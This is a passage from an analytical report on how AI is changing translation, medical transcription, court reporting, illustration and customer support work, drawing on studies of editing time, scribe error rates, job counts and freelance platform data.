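No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Two-thirds of the editors given highlights were slower with them on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on the social media posts. Only three editors used each kind of highlight in each language, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

Highlights did help with serious mistakes. Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, and editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of them than editors without. Most editors said that the highlights had not influenced them, and several found them distracting because they often marked correct text. For the review threshold, this means that the highlights made the check somewhat more valuable but did not reduce the effort it took.

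A more ambitious approach lets models decide whether a person needs to check a translation at all. In one study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) of the European Association for Machine Translation, several large language models judged whether a translation was fit to publish, meaning free of major or critical errors. A statistical method combined their judgments, and the result was as good as or better than the best single model's in nearly every test across three subject areas and nine language pairs. The researchers consider fully automatic decisions viable for companies.

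Suppose such a jury clears 70 texts out of 100 and sends the other 30 to a reviewer. The average cost of human checking then falls from $10 to $3 per 1,000 words. A client who would not pay $10 to check everything might well pay $3, so a jury can lead to some human review where there would otherwise be none. Where clients already pay to check everything, the jury removes 70 per cent of the reviewers' work.

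Whether that saving is worth it depends on the errors in the 70 texts, and automatic judges can be badly wrong about quality. When Sarti and colleagues scored the corrected biomedical texts with a leading automatic metric, the scores barely improved, although professional graders found large improvements. Several models can also miss the same errors, particularly if they learned from similar data. Nobody can test a translation as they would test code or a formal proof, so a jury's verdict is still only a set of judgments.

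Automatic checking is nevertheless getting cheaper. In the same proceedings, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rate translations nearly as well as much larger commercial ones. A hospital or law firm could run a model of that size itself, without sending documents to anyone else.

AI is also taking over part of the correcting. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), who work at the language company Welocalize, tested a system that revises machine translations by consulting style guides and earlier translations. Welocalize was testing its own system, but the material came from real jobs, and sixty professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 segments in ten languages. The system consistently beat generic translation engines. A human editor who checks the output of such a system finds fewer errors per hour of reading.

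### Time to edit

The company Translated has tracked time to edit since 2011. Its freelancers work in Matecat, an online editor that shows them a machine's suggestion for each sentence and records how long they spend on it. Time to edit is the time spent on the sentence divided by the number of words in the original.

According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023), the average time spent editing a machine translation fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. The data came from 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The decline was close to a straight line, although the firm, Translated, had expected sudden drops whenever a better kind of engine arrived. Its explanation is that each further gain in quality needed exponentially more computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, and that these grew fast enough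 to keep quality rising steadily.

Translated's benchmark is about one second a word, the time its best translators take to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The average for machine drafts had fallen by 1.5 seconds in about seven years, or roughly 0.2 seconds a year. At that pace it would fall by the remaining second in a little under five years, so MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives 2027 or 2028 as the date. The company calls this point "singularity", though the word more often refers to machines overtaking human intelligence.

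At one second a word, a post-editor would only be reading the machine draft and would spend no time correcting it. At two seconds a word and $36 an hour, post-editing 1,000 words costs $20, which is already cheaper than translating from scratch. At one second it would cost $10, and whether translators had any work on an ordinary text would depend on the review threshold. Translated (2022) nevertheless predicted that reaching this point, which it calls singularity, would bring a tenfold rise in requests for professional translation. For that to happen, clients would have to buy far more checked text even as the errors that justify the checking disappeared.

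If the linear decline had continued, the average would have been about 1.25 seconds by July 2026. Translated does not appear to have published a newer average than the 2 seconds it reported in 2022. Its page on AI first drafts mentions a linear decline over more than a decade but gives no current value. Its guide for non-experts calls anything below 2.4 seconds nearly human quality, but that is a rule of thumb and may be a confusion with Lara's 2.4 errors per 1,000 words. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) still gave a figure of about 2 seconds.

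The company has meanwhile changed the measures it advertises. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* measures progress towards "language singularity" in errors per 1,000 words, and the overview of Lara 3 leads with the share of sentences that at least two of three professional reviewers approve. The company still recommends that customers measure time to edit. The change may be innocent, but outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast, which has about a year left to run, is on track.

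### Is translation a clock for general AI?

Trombetti presented the line as a forecast for AI in general, not just translation. He told TNW that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI", and his company claimed to have measured how fast AI is approaching singularity. The argument holds only if the line accurately tracks translation quality and translation quality is a good measure of intelligence in general.

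The record comes from Translated, a company that sells machine translation, and nobody outside it can rerun the analysis. The company does disclose, in describing how it selected the data, that it removed every sentence the translator left unedited, and this choice undermines the forecast. The one-second benchmark is the time for checking text that needs no editing. A sentence that needs a correction takes reading time plus correction time, so an average over such sentences should stay above the benchmark however good the engine becomes. That average could reach one second only if translators read machine drafts faster than they read their colleagues' work. The same choice also hides progress, because sentences that a better engine gets exactly right drop out of the average.

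The mix of work may have changed as well. Translated made the years more comparable by keeping only six major languages and leaving out large customers' jobs, but it did not say that it held subject matter constant. If clients sent simpler texts over time, the average would have fallen even without better engines. Translators could also switch engines when they liked, which the company thinks is why the line is so smooth. If so, the line partly reflects how fast translators adopted new engines. They might also have become less careful, but the company reasonably points out that the error rate in finished translations barely changed.

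Even a perfect record of translation would describe only one task, which translators mostly do a sentence at a time with the source text in front of them. Trombetti limited his forecast to the top ten languages and texts of average complexity, and said that for some rare languages and subjects the point he forecast might never come. Writing a large program or planning an experiment also involves deciding what to do, and editing time does not measure that.

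His best evidence is that translation systems used the transformer years before chatbots did, but translation doesn't always get new methods first. The translation model Lara 3 learned partly from an automatic judge's feedback on its practice translations, and developers of general chatbots had already used related training methods for years.

Translated's own tests of Lara 3 are also evidence against the clock. The company's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that professional translators, in blind comparisons on a public benchmark, rated the model slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading general models. Lara is a translation model, while the other two can also write software and carry out research tasks. A system can therefore lead in translation without general ability, though general ability apparently brings good translation with it.

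## Transcription: which work stays with people after speech recognition

Medical transcription has gone further through the four-stage pattern than translation has. Many American doctors now get a full draft of the clinical note that no transcriptionist has worked on, and they check it themselves.

### From the foot pedal to the conversation

For decades doctors dictated their notes and transcriptionists typed them. *Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001) describes how the transcriptionist listened through a headset, paused the recording with a foot pedal, typed the text, put it in a set format and returned it to the doctor to review and sign.

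Speech recognition software now writes the first draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it while listening to the recording. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, this has become the most common method, so the typical American medical transcriptionist is a post-editor.

Ambient scribes, which American hospitals began to introduce widely around 2023, record the doctor talking with the patient and draft a note from the conversation, so the doctor doesn't have to dictate one. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that this is a different task from dictation. Dictation software transcribes speech the doctor meant for the record, whereas an ambient scribe also has to interpret the conversation, so it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. Adoption has been fast. *Beyond human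 ears* cites one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months.

### Where the jobs went

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted medical transcriptionists since before speech recognition was common. The table combines the bureau's figures for 1999, 2010, 2020 and 2025 with a 2016 figure from *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*, a careers site's copy of the bureau's text.

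| Year | Jobs | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | close to 100,000, employees only | $11.67 |
| 2010 | 95,100 | $15.82 |
| 2016 | 57,400 | not given |
| 2020 | 49,530, employees only | $16.96 |
| 2025 | 42,000 | $19.43 |

The occupation is now about 44 per cent of its 2010 size. It lost 37,700 jobs between 2010 and 2016, about 8 per cent a year, and another 15,400 by 2025, about 3 per cent a year. So roughly 70 per cent of the loss came before 2017, well before ambient scribes.

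Three changes contributed to the loss of US transcription jobs. Speech recognition lets fewer transcriptionists handle the same amount of dictation. Offshoring moves the typing to workers in another country, as when American companies sent recordings to India. Electronic records let doctors type their notes straight into the patient's file, which leaves no recording to transcribe.

The bureau's counts don't show how much of the loss each of the three caused. Its current explanation mentions only technology, and its 2016 outlook groups speech recognition with electronic records because both let physicians write up a visit on the spot. The timing suggests that electronic records mattered a lot. The federal government began paying doctors and hospitals to adopt them in 2011, while employment was falling fastest, and speech recognition was much weaker then than it is now. If that is right, much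 of the work moved to doctors before software could do it well. A forecaster who compared the software's accuracy with a transcriptionist's would have expected the decline later.

The wage figures show no early warning of transcriptionists' job losses. The median hourly wage rose by 36 per cent between 1999 and 2010, slightly faster than US consumer prices. Over the next 15 years it rose by only 23 per cent while prices rose by almost half, so its buying power fell by about a sixth. Translators' relative pay seems to have peaked about ten years before their employment fell, but transcriptionists' real pay and employment fell over the same period. Because the figures are so many years apart, transcriptionists' pay could still have started falling a few years before their employment did. Employers may also find it easier to leave posts unfilled than to cut the wages of people who stay, whereas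 a client can offer a freelancer less.

### What the software gets wrong

The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At a rate of 5 per cent, the transcript of a 1,500-word conversation contains 75 errors.

The measure gives every wrong word the same weight, which is a serious weakness in medicine. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by cardiologists who tried an ambient scribe in Dutch, reports that the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". The measure counts that as one wrong word, the same as a misheard "well". It also doesn't suit ambient scribes, because a clinical note summarises the conversation and has no word-for-word original to match. Researchers therefore mostly grade the notes.

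The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a comparison by the Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the software did worst with the noise and the masks. The scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they don't measure how many words the software transcribed incorrectly.

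*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. One AI model proposed possible errors, and then the same model and a second one from another company each tried to refute them. In 31.3 per cent of the notes, at least one error survived. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. During one call the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the note still described the rash as if someone had looked at it.

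A measured error rate depends heavily on how strictly the errors are reviewed. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. When hospitals compare products by their advertised error rates, the differences could easily come from how the errors were reviewed.

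In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians graded AI-drafted notes on their own visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18 per cent of 356 notes left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5 per cent contained something invented. In 5.3 per cent, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain. The Dutch cardiologists found a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy. These are estimates of possible harm from errors that physicians caught, so they do not show how often invented text has injured anyone.

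### How much time doctors save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months one group had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another had a competing scribe called Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the third group, and DAX did not change it significantly. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one.

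A second randomised trial found that ambient AI scribes saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day without making notes worse, according to Consultant360's summary, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It used difference-in-differences on 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom had received an AI scribe. Adopters spent an estimated 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours with patients than they would have without the scribe. Their recorded time fell by only about seven minutes, while the time of colleagues without a scribe rose by about as much. The estimate is therefore valid only if adopters' time would also have risen without the scribe, and at four of the five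 centres they had chosen to adopt it. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, and adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

Because electronic timestamps can misstate how long documentation takes, Tan and Heng (2026) had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Over 169 consultations, documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without, a saving of 15 per cent, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study of an American emergency department, found a larger saving of 28 per cent, or 73 seconds per patient.

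Most of these savings are much smaller than in translation, where post-editors at one agency needed 40 per cent less time per word. Doctors still have to read each draft, and the errors are hard to find. *For the record*, a review of the field, explains that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. It cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

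Human scribes, who sit in on visits and write the notes, may save doctors more time than AI scribes do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a 36 per cent cut in documentation time at two emergency departments that used human scribes, compared with 28 per cent for AI scribes in the emergency department study. The departments were different, so the gap may have other causes.

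### Who does the checking now

Doctors also reviewed and signed their notes when transcriptionists typed them from recordings. The transcriptionist's corrections came before that signature, so a clinic could drop them and still have a signed note. Checking an ambient scribe's draft would also take a long time for a transcriptionist who was not in the room, because they would have to listen to the whole consultation. The consultations in Singapore lasted about 11 minutes. Listening to one would cost only about $3.50 at the median wage, but the doctor would still have to read the note before signing it.

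Some doctors check very little. Physicians in the Davis pilot made no changes to 14.9 per cent of the notes that had editing records. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the others, a little under 1 per cent of all notes would contain an uncorrected one. The true share could be lower, because doctors may leave a note alone when it is good, or higher, because the physicians who graded drafts for the study were probably reading more carefully than usual. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* found no recorded edits in 138,196 of a European health system's notes. Some of those doctors may have discarded the draft or edited it in another program.

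Because of liability, therefore, someone still checks the note, but it is the doctor rather than a transcriptionist. No general rule requires a medical transcriptionist, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that they do not need certification. Of the 42,000 who remain, 39 per cent work in doctors' offices, where some also answer the phone and greet patients. Another 30 per cent work in administrative and support services, which include transcription companies, at a median of $33,280 a year, compared with $46,750 in hospitals. The bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by a further 4 per cent by 2035. Most of these workers seem to be ordinary post-editors whose employers still use dictation, and few are residual specialists.

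### Captions and court records

Video sites and meeting software now caption speech automatically, usually without a person checking the text. Most viewers can replay an unclear sentence, and a wrong word in a cooking video does little harm. Much of this material, like much of the text people put through Google Translate, would never have gone to a paid professional. People still write live captions for some television programmes and events, mainly for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers.

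The bureau counts these captioners with court reporters, who produce word-for-word records of trials and depositions, the sworn interviews lawyers hold before a trial. The two groups held 17,700 jobs in 2024, according to the bureau's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*. In May 2025 the median court reporter earned $72,420, 79 per cent more than the median medical transcriptionist, although both occupations typically require the same level of education. The difficulty of machine shorthand explains some of the gap, and legal rules probably explain much of the rest. Court reporters' pay has roughly kept up with prices since 2004, when the median was $42,720, according to the bureau's *Captioning and court reporting in the 21st century* (2006).

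California generally bars its courts from making the official record with electronic equipment, except in limited civil cases, misdemeanours and infractions, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2025) explains. But the courts did not have enough reporters. Community Legal Aid SoCal, which backed a legal challenge, counted more than a million proceedings in one year that went ahead without a verbatim record. A person without a record may be unable to appeal against a judge's mistake.

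In August 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* that courts may have to record hearings for people who cannot afford a private reporter (Horvitz & Levy, *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording*, 2026). The court acknowledged that an accurate record does not technically require a court reporter, and that federal courts and many states already use audio recordings. By November, people in certain cases in Los Angeles could ask for an official recording (Dangelantonio, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings*, 2026). The statute prohibiting most electronic recording had protected reporters' work, but the shortage of reporters gave the court a reason to weaken it.

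The Supreme Court of Texas went further for depositions in December 2026, in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026). Lawyers for a man suing his former employer had recorded a deposition on Zoom and sent it to Skribe, a company that combines speech-to-text software with a human transcriptionist who is not a certified reporter. The employer argued that state law required a certified reporter, though it never questioned the transcript's accuracy, and the trial court threw the transcript out. The Supreme Court held that the law does not prescribe a method for transcribing a deposition that lawyers have recorded on audio or video, and that either side may use any reliable one. It did not rule on whether Skribe's method is reliable. A judge can still order a certified reporter to redo a transcript, but the side that objects must now show that the transcript or the method is unreliable. Texas reporters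 can no longer rely on certification alone to get this work, and will have to persuade lawyers that a better transcript is worth the extra money.

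## Illustration: clients who stop commissioning

Much of illustration skipped the middle of the four-stage pattern, and many illustrators lost commissions without ever having worked as post-editors. This is probably because a client who generates a picture can judge it without an illustrator's help, whereas doctors still had to check the notes after American clinics stopped using transcriptionists.

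### From brief to licence

When a coffee company wants a drawing for its packaging, its art director might send an illustrator a brief with the subject, size, deadline and fee. The illustrator returns a few rough sketches, the art director picks one and asks for changes, and the illustrator draws the final version, often with another round of revisions. The company usually pays for a licence to use the drawing in agreed ways, and the illustrator keeps the copyright. ZURB's *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common* advises clients to name the channels, territories and duration of use in the brief. Otherwise an artist may price a drawing for a small campaign and then see it used worldwide.

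An art director using an image generator types in the brief, looks at a dozen results and picks one. The art director still goes through sketches and revisions, but with the software instead of an illustrator, and pays no licence fee. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) puts the price of NovelAI, a generator of anime-style pictures launched in October 2022, at as little as $10 a month. One illustrator told Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* that cover art that paid about £450 fifteen years ago now sometimes pays £350. At $10 a month, £350 would pay for more than three years of NovelAI.

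Clients who can't read a translation may need someone to check it, but an art director can see whether a drawing suits the packaging. Correcting a picture can also be harder than correcting a text. A translator can change one wrong word and leave the rest, but a generated picture usually arrives as a single flat image, so fixing the light or a figure's pose may mean repainting much of it. Some pictures need an expert check, such as a diagram in a surgical textbook, but a surgeon could do that instead of an illustrator.

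Illustrators don't seem to have a standard, separate lower rate for correcting AI drafts, so a forecaster who waited for one would have missed the lost commissions. A forecaster could miss lost software work in the same way if customers generate small programs instead of hiring developers.

### What the freelance platforms show

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who offered design, image editing and art with those in less exposed fields, before and after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Its rival Midjourney followed in July. The exposed freelancers got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have,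 and earned 5.2 per cent less.

Freelancers in the data averaged only about $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss was roughly $10 a month. But the data cover only profiles still active in April 2023, so freelancers who had already given up are missing, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, adds that the losses were still growing when the data ended.

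Freelancers with better records were no safer, and they may have lost more. The evidence that they lost more is only suggestive, because many of the estimates are not statistically significant. Hui and colleagues offer two plausible explanations: weaker freelancers gained more from using AI themselves, and top freelancers kept charging high prices while a cheap substitute appeared. Either would count against the idea that the best people in a profession become the specialists who do the work AI can't. Clients may give high ratings to work that a machine could also do.

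*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) measured demand more directly by counting 1.39 million job posts on a leading platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After the image generators came out, posts for image work fell by 17 per cent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video services. The drop was 18.5 per cent for graphic design and 15.6 per cent for 3D modelling.

The 17 per cent figure seems to be an average over countries and weeks, in which a country with a handful of posts counts as much as one with thousands. A cruder calculation from the paper's summary statistics suggests that total image work fell by only about 1 per cent relative to the comparison jobs. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6 to 30.2 per cent of all posts in the sample, while the comparison jobs rose from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent. Clients in small markets may have cut back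 much more than clients in large ones, or the averaging may exaggerate the fall. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Kenya, also cites an earlier study of Upwork that found no effect on image work. The early evidence that demand fell is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on the size of the fall is poor.

More recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in how people interpret the figures. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Art and illustration made up 5.9 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, but only 1.1 per cent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. That share of posts was down about a ninth from 1.24 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share for the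 much larger category of graphic, editorial and presentation design barely changed, and the share for video and animation grew from 8.6 to 10 per cent.

These figures are shares, so the number of illustration posts could have risen if Upwork grew fast enough. Many of the ChatGPT pictures were for personal use, and nobody would have paid an illustrator to make them. Still, illustration's share of Upwork posts fell three to four years after the first good image generators appeared, while the share for work on moving pictures rose.

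Broader labour data are less alarming. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* finds no strong negative effect on creative workers so far, with a clearer response in hours than in earnings. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US postings for creative professionals rose over six months, though Adobe sells both creative software and AI tools. These results are compatible with the platform studies, because both cover creative workers in general and job postings are mostly for employees, so a fall in small commissions would hardly show up.

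### Artists who never adopted AI

Kim and her colleagues studied Pixiv, the largest site for sharing anime- and manga-style art, before and after NovelAI's launch. By November 2022, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of comics. Under 0.5 per cent of the illustrators already on the site switched to posting mainly AI images, and newcomers accounted for about 90 per cent of AI-generated illustrations. These newcomers uploaded an average of 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

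Using comic artists as the comparison group, Kim and colleagues estimate that established illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer works after the launch. The drop was 14.3 per cent for those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions. Viewers also bookmarked human illustrations less. Both uploads and bookmarks fell most for the franchises that attracted the most AI pictures, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from a wider range of franchises.

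The study measured uploads, not commissions, and only 2.3 per cent of the illustrators posted mainly commercial work, so part of the drop may be hobbyists becoming discouraged. It also couldn't detect artists who used AI for a first sketch and drew the rest. But it shows a market changing within weeks while almost none of its established illustrators changed how they worked. Surveys of AI use within a profession can miss this kind of competition.

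### What illustrators report

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed 787 of its members in early 2024. According to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*, 26 per cent of illustrators had lost work to generative AI, while 12 per cent had used it in their work and 5 per cent had done so because a publisher or other client asked. If illustrators were becoming post-editors, who correct AI output, more of them should have used it at a client's request. Among translators, 36 per cent had lost work to AI and 37 per cent had used it.

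In January 2026 several British creators' organisations published a joint report which found that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, according to The Independent. This doesn't show a rise from 26 per cent, because the report pools separate surveys by different bodies. Those bodies were also campaigning for regulation. The Association of Illustrators says in *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a questionnaire for a later round of evidence, that answers will inform its campaigning, so illustrators who have lost work have more reason to reply.

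Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these, 54 per cent said AI had reduced their income, and 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work. The researchers recruited through a convention, personal contacts and social media, and acknowledge that artists with strong negative views may be over-represented. This is very likely, since 99 per cent of respondents disliked generative AI.

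A different sample gives nearly the opposite picture of adoption. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used AI. One of them said that AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. These freelancers compete largely on price and speed, so most would struggle to compete without a tool that saves days.

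Illustrators' incomes were also falling long before image generators appeared. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that the median self-employed income of British visual artists fell by 47.5 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Good image generators had existed for only about a year by then, so they can't explain most of the decline. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States but shrinking for part-timers, as one would expect if small, occasional jobs disappeared first.

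### Where artists do correct generated images

Some artists do receive machine drafts. A 3D artist told Jiang and colleagues that clients had sent generated images as a starting point. In a games studio, similar work might mean cleaning up concept art, the pictures that guide the people who build the characters and scenery. The artist would have to make a costume match from front and back, for example, so that a modeller could build it. Upwork's clients also post jobs for improving AI output, which Chin and her colleagues count as AI-related work. Fixed budgets for AI-related posts are about 52 per cent higher than for other posts in the same line of work, but that category also includes building chatbots and AI video, so the figure is a poor guide to what clean-up pays.

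Retouching is closer to the aid stage. Photoshop can now extend a background or fill in a gap, and the artist decides what to keep. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, tested AI assistance in an experiment with professional illustrators. The assistance improved their work quickly at the start, but further effort then added much less, and a significant number chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. An illustrator who does this regularly sells something closer to what the client could generate alone.

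The middle stages seem to be more common where an employer decides how artists work. In Jiang's survey, respondents whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers. A company can tell its staff to start from generated drafts, but a client who is happy with a generated draft has little reason to hire a freelancer. If this is right, a profession of employees is more likely than a profession of freelancers to go through all four stages, which is one reason to be careful about applying illustration's history to software developers.

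### What protects the remaining work

A recognised style protects an illustrator less than it used to. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that could imitate the look of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI's chief executive said the service gained a million users in one hour. Copyright protects particular pictures but generally not styles. The art director Amber Day told Creative Boom that her clients now care more about message and voice because styles have become easy to copy. A famous illustrator still has a name worth printing on a cover, but most illustrators do not.

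The need for consistency protected comic artists on Pixiv in 2022, because a character's hair and clothes must stay the same from panel to panel and NovelAI often changed them. Generators have since become much better at repeating a character. Children's publishing, where a picture book needs the same characters on every page, still looked strong in the 2025 illustrators' survey, but this may be due more to publishers' preferences than to the software's limits.

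Copyright in the finished image is a stronger reason to hire a person. In the United States, only a work with a human author can have copyright, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. A company that generates its mascot with AI may therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it, a serious problem that hardly matters for a picture in a blog post. The rule could also create some post-editing work, because an artist's own changes to a generated image can qualify for protection. Artists in Jiang's survey said that clients who discouraged AI typically worried about copyright, quality and reputation.

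Some buyers don't want generated pictures. Many conventions ban them from the tables where artists sell prints, and one illustrator told Jiang and his colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone caught using AI. Another said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers. But buyers can avoid generated pictures only if they can recognize them, and one artist in the survey now records the making of most pieces to disprove false accusations of using AI.

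Resistance to AI-generated images seems to be weak where buyers don't care who made a picture. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online image marketplace that began to include AI-generated images. The total number of images for sale rose sharply, the number made by people fell steeply, and buyers tended to choose the generated ones.

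## Customer support: help for agents and replacement of agents

Companies are automating customer support in two ways. Some software suggests replies to a human agent, who decides what to send. Other systems answer the customer directly and pass on to an agent only what they cannot resolve. Many companies use both, so support can be at the aid stage for difficult contacts and the residual specialist stage for easy ones.

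### How a contact reaches a person

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. A customer with a refund problem first meets a chatbot, which looks up the order and offers solutions from a fixed list. If none works, the customer can move to a human agent in the same window, and an algorithm chooses the agent based partly on past performance. Both this handover and an agent's handover to a supervisor are called escalations.

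The resolution rate is the share of contacts that end with the problem solved. Companies can rarely observe this directly, so for a chatbot, a convenient substitute is the share of customers who never ask for a human agent. But a customer who closes the chat may have the answer, may have given up, or may have left to look for a phone number.

If 1,000 people contact a chatbot and 300 ask for an agent, the company could report a resolution rate of 70 per cent. But if 150 of the other 700 come back within days about the same problem and 100 give up, the chatbot solved 450 problems, or 45 per cent. Counting repeat contacts would identify the 150 who came back but not the 100 who gave up, who may switch to another company. Repeat contacts are also common after conversations with a person. On Taobao, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38 per cent of agents' chats,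 though some may only have been checking on a refund.

Chatbots also tend to get the easy contacts. If half of all contacts take an agent 5 minutes and half take 15, a chatbot that resolves all the short ones handles 50 per cent of contacts but saves only 25 per cent of agents' time. The agents' average conversation then lengthens from 10 minutes to 15, although no agent has become slower.

### Suggested replies

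The best-known evidence on suggested replies comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). The paper studies 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses on behalf of a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats went to whichever agent was free and lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The AI assistant used an OpenAI GPT model that its developer had trained further on past chats to favour the habits of the best agents. It suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore, and gave them links to technical documents.

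The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Because the company could train only a few agents at a time, people on the same team got access in different months. This let the researchers use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in the performance of agents who had access with changes among those who didn't yet have it. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2 to 2.3. Agents finished each chat about 9 per cent sooner and handled more chats at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved barely changed.

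New and less skilled agents became about 30 per cent more productive. The fifth of agents with the weakest earlier record gained 36 per cent, while the top fifth, and agents with more than a year in the job, did not become more productive. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

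Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents gained nothing. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something. That suggests they were not just doing what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting", in which novices submit the machine's output without learning.

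The main weakness is that managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already somewhat more productive. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each agent with their own earlier performance. A small randomised pilot found an effect in the same direction, though the records don't identify its control group.

Ni and colleagues ran a larger randomised test on Taobao for four weeks in early 2024, with 5,940 agents who had less than a year's experience, and found much smaller gains. Access to an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution shortened chats by 1.1 per cent. Agents used it in only about a fifth of chats, and the researchers estimate that using it in every chat would have shortened them by about 4 per cent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. The best agents' customers gave lower ratings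 and came back more often, apparently because these agents were handling several chats at once and took longer to return to each one.

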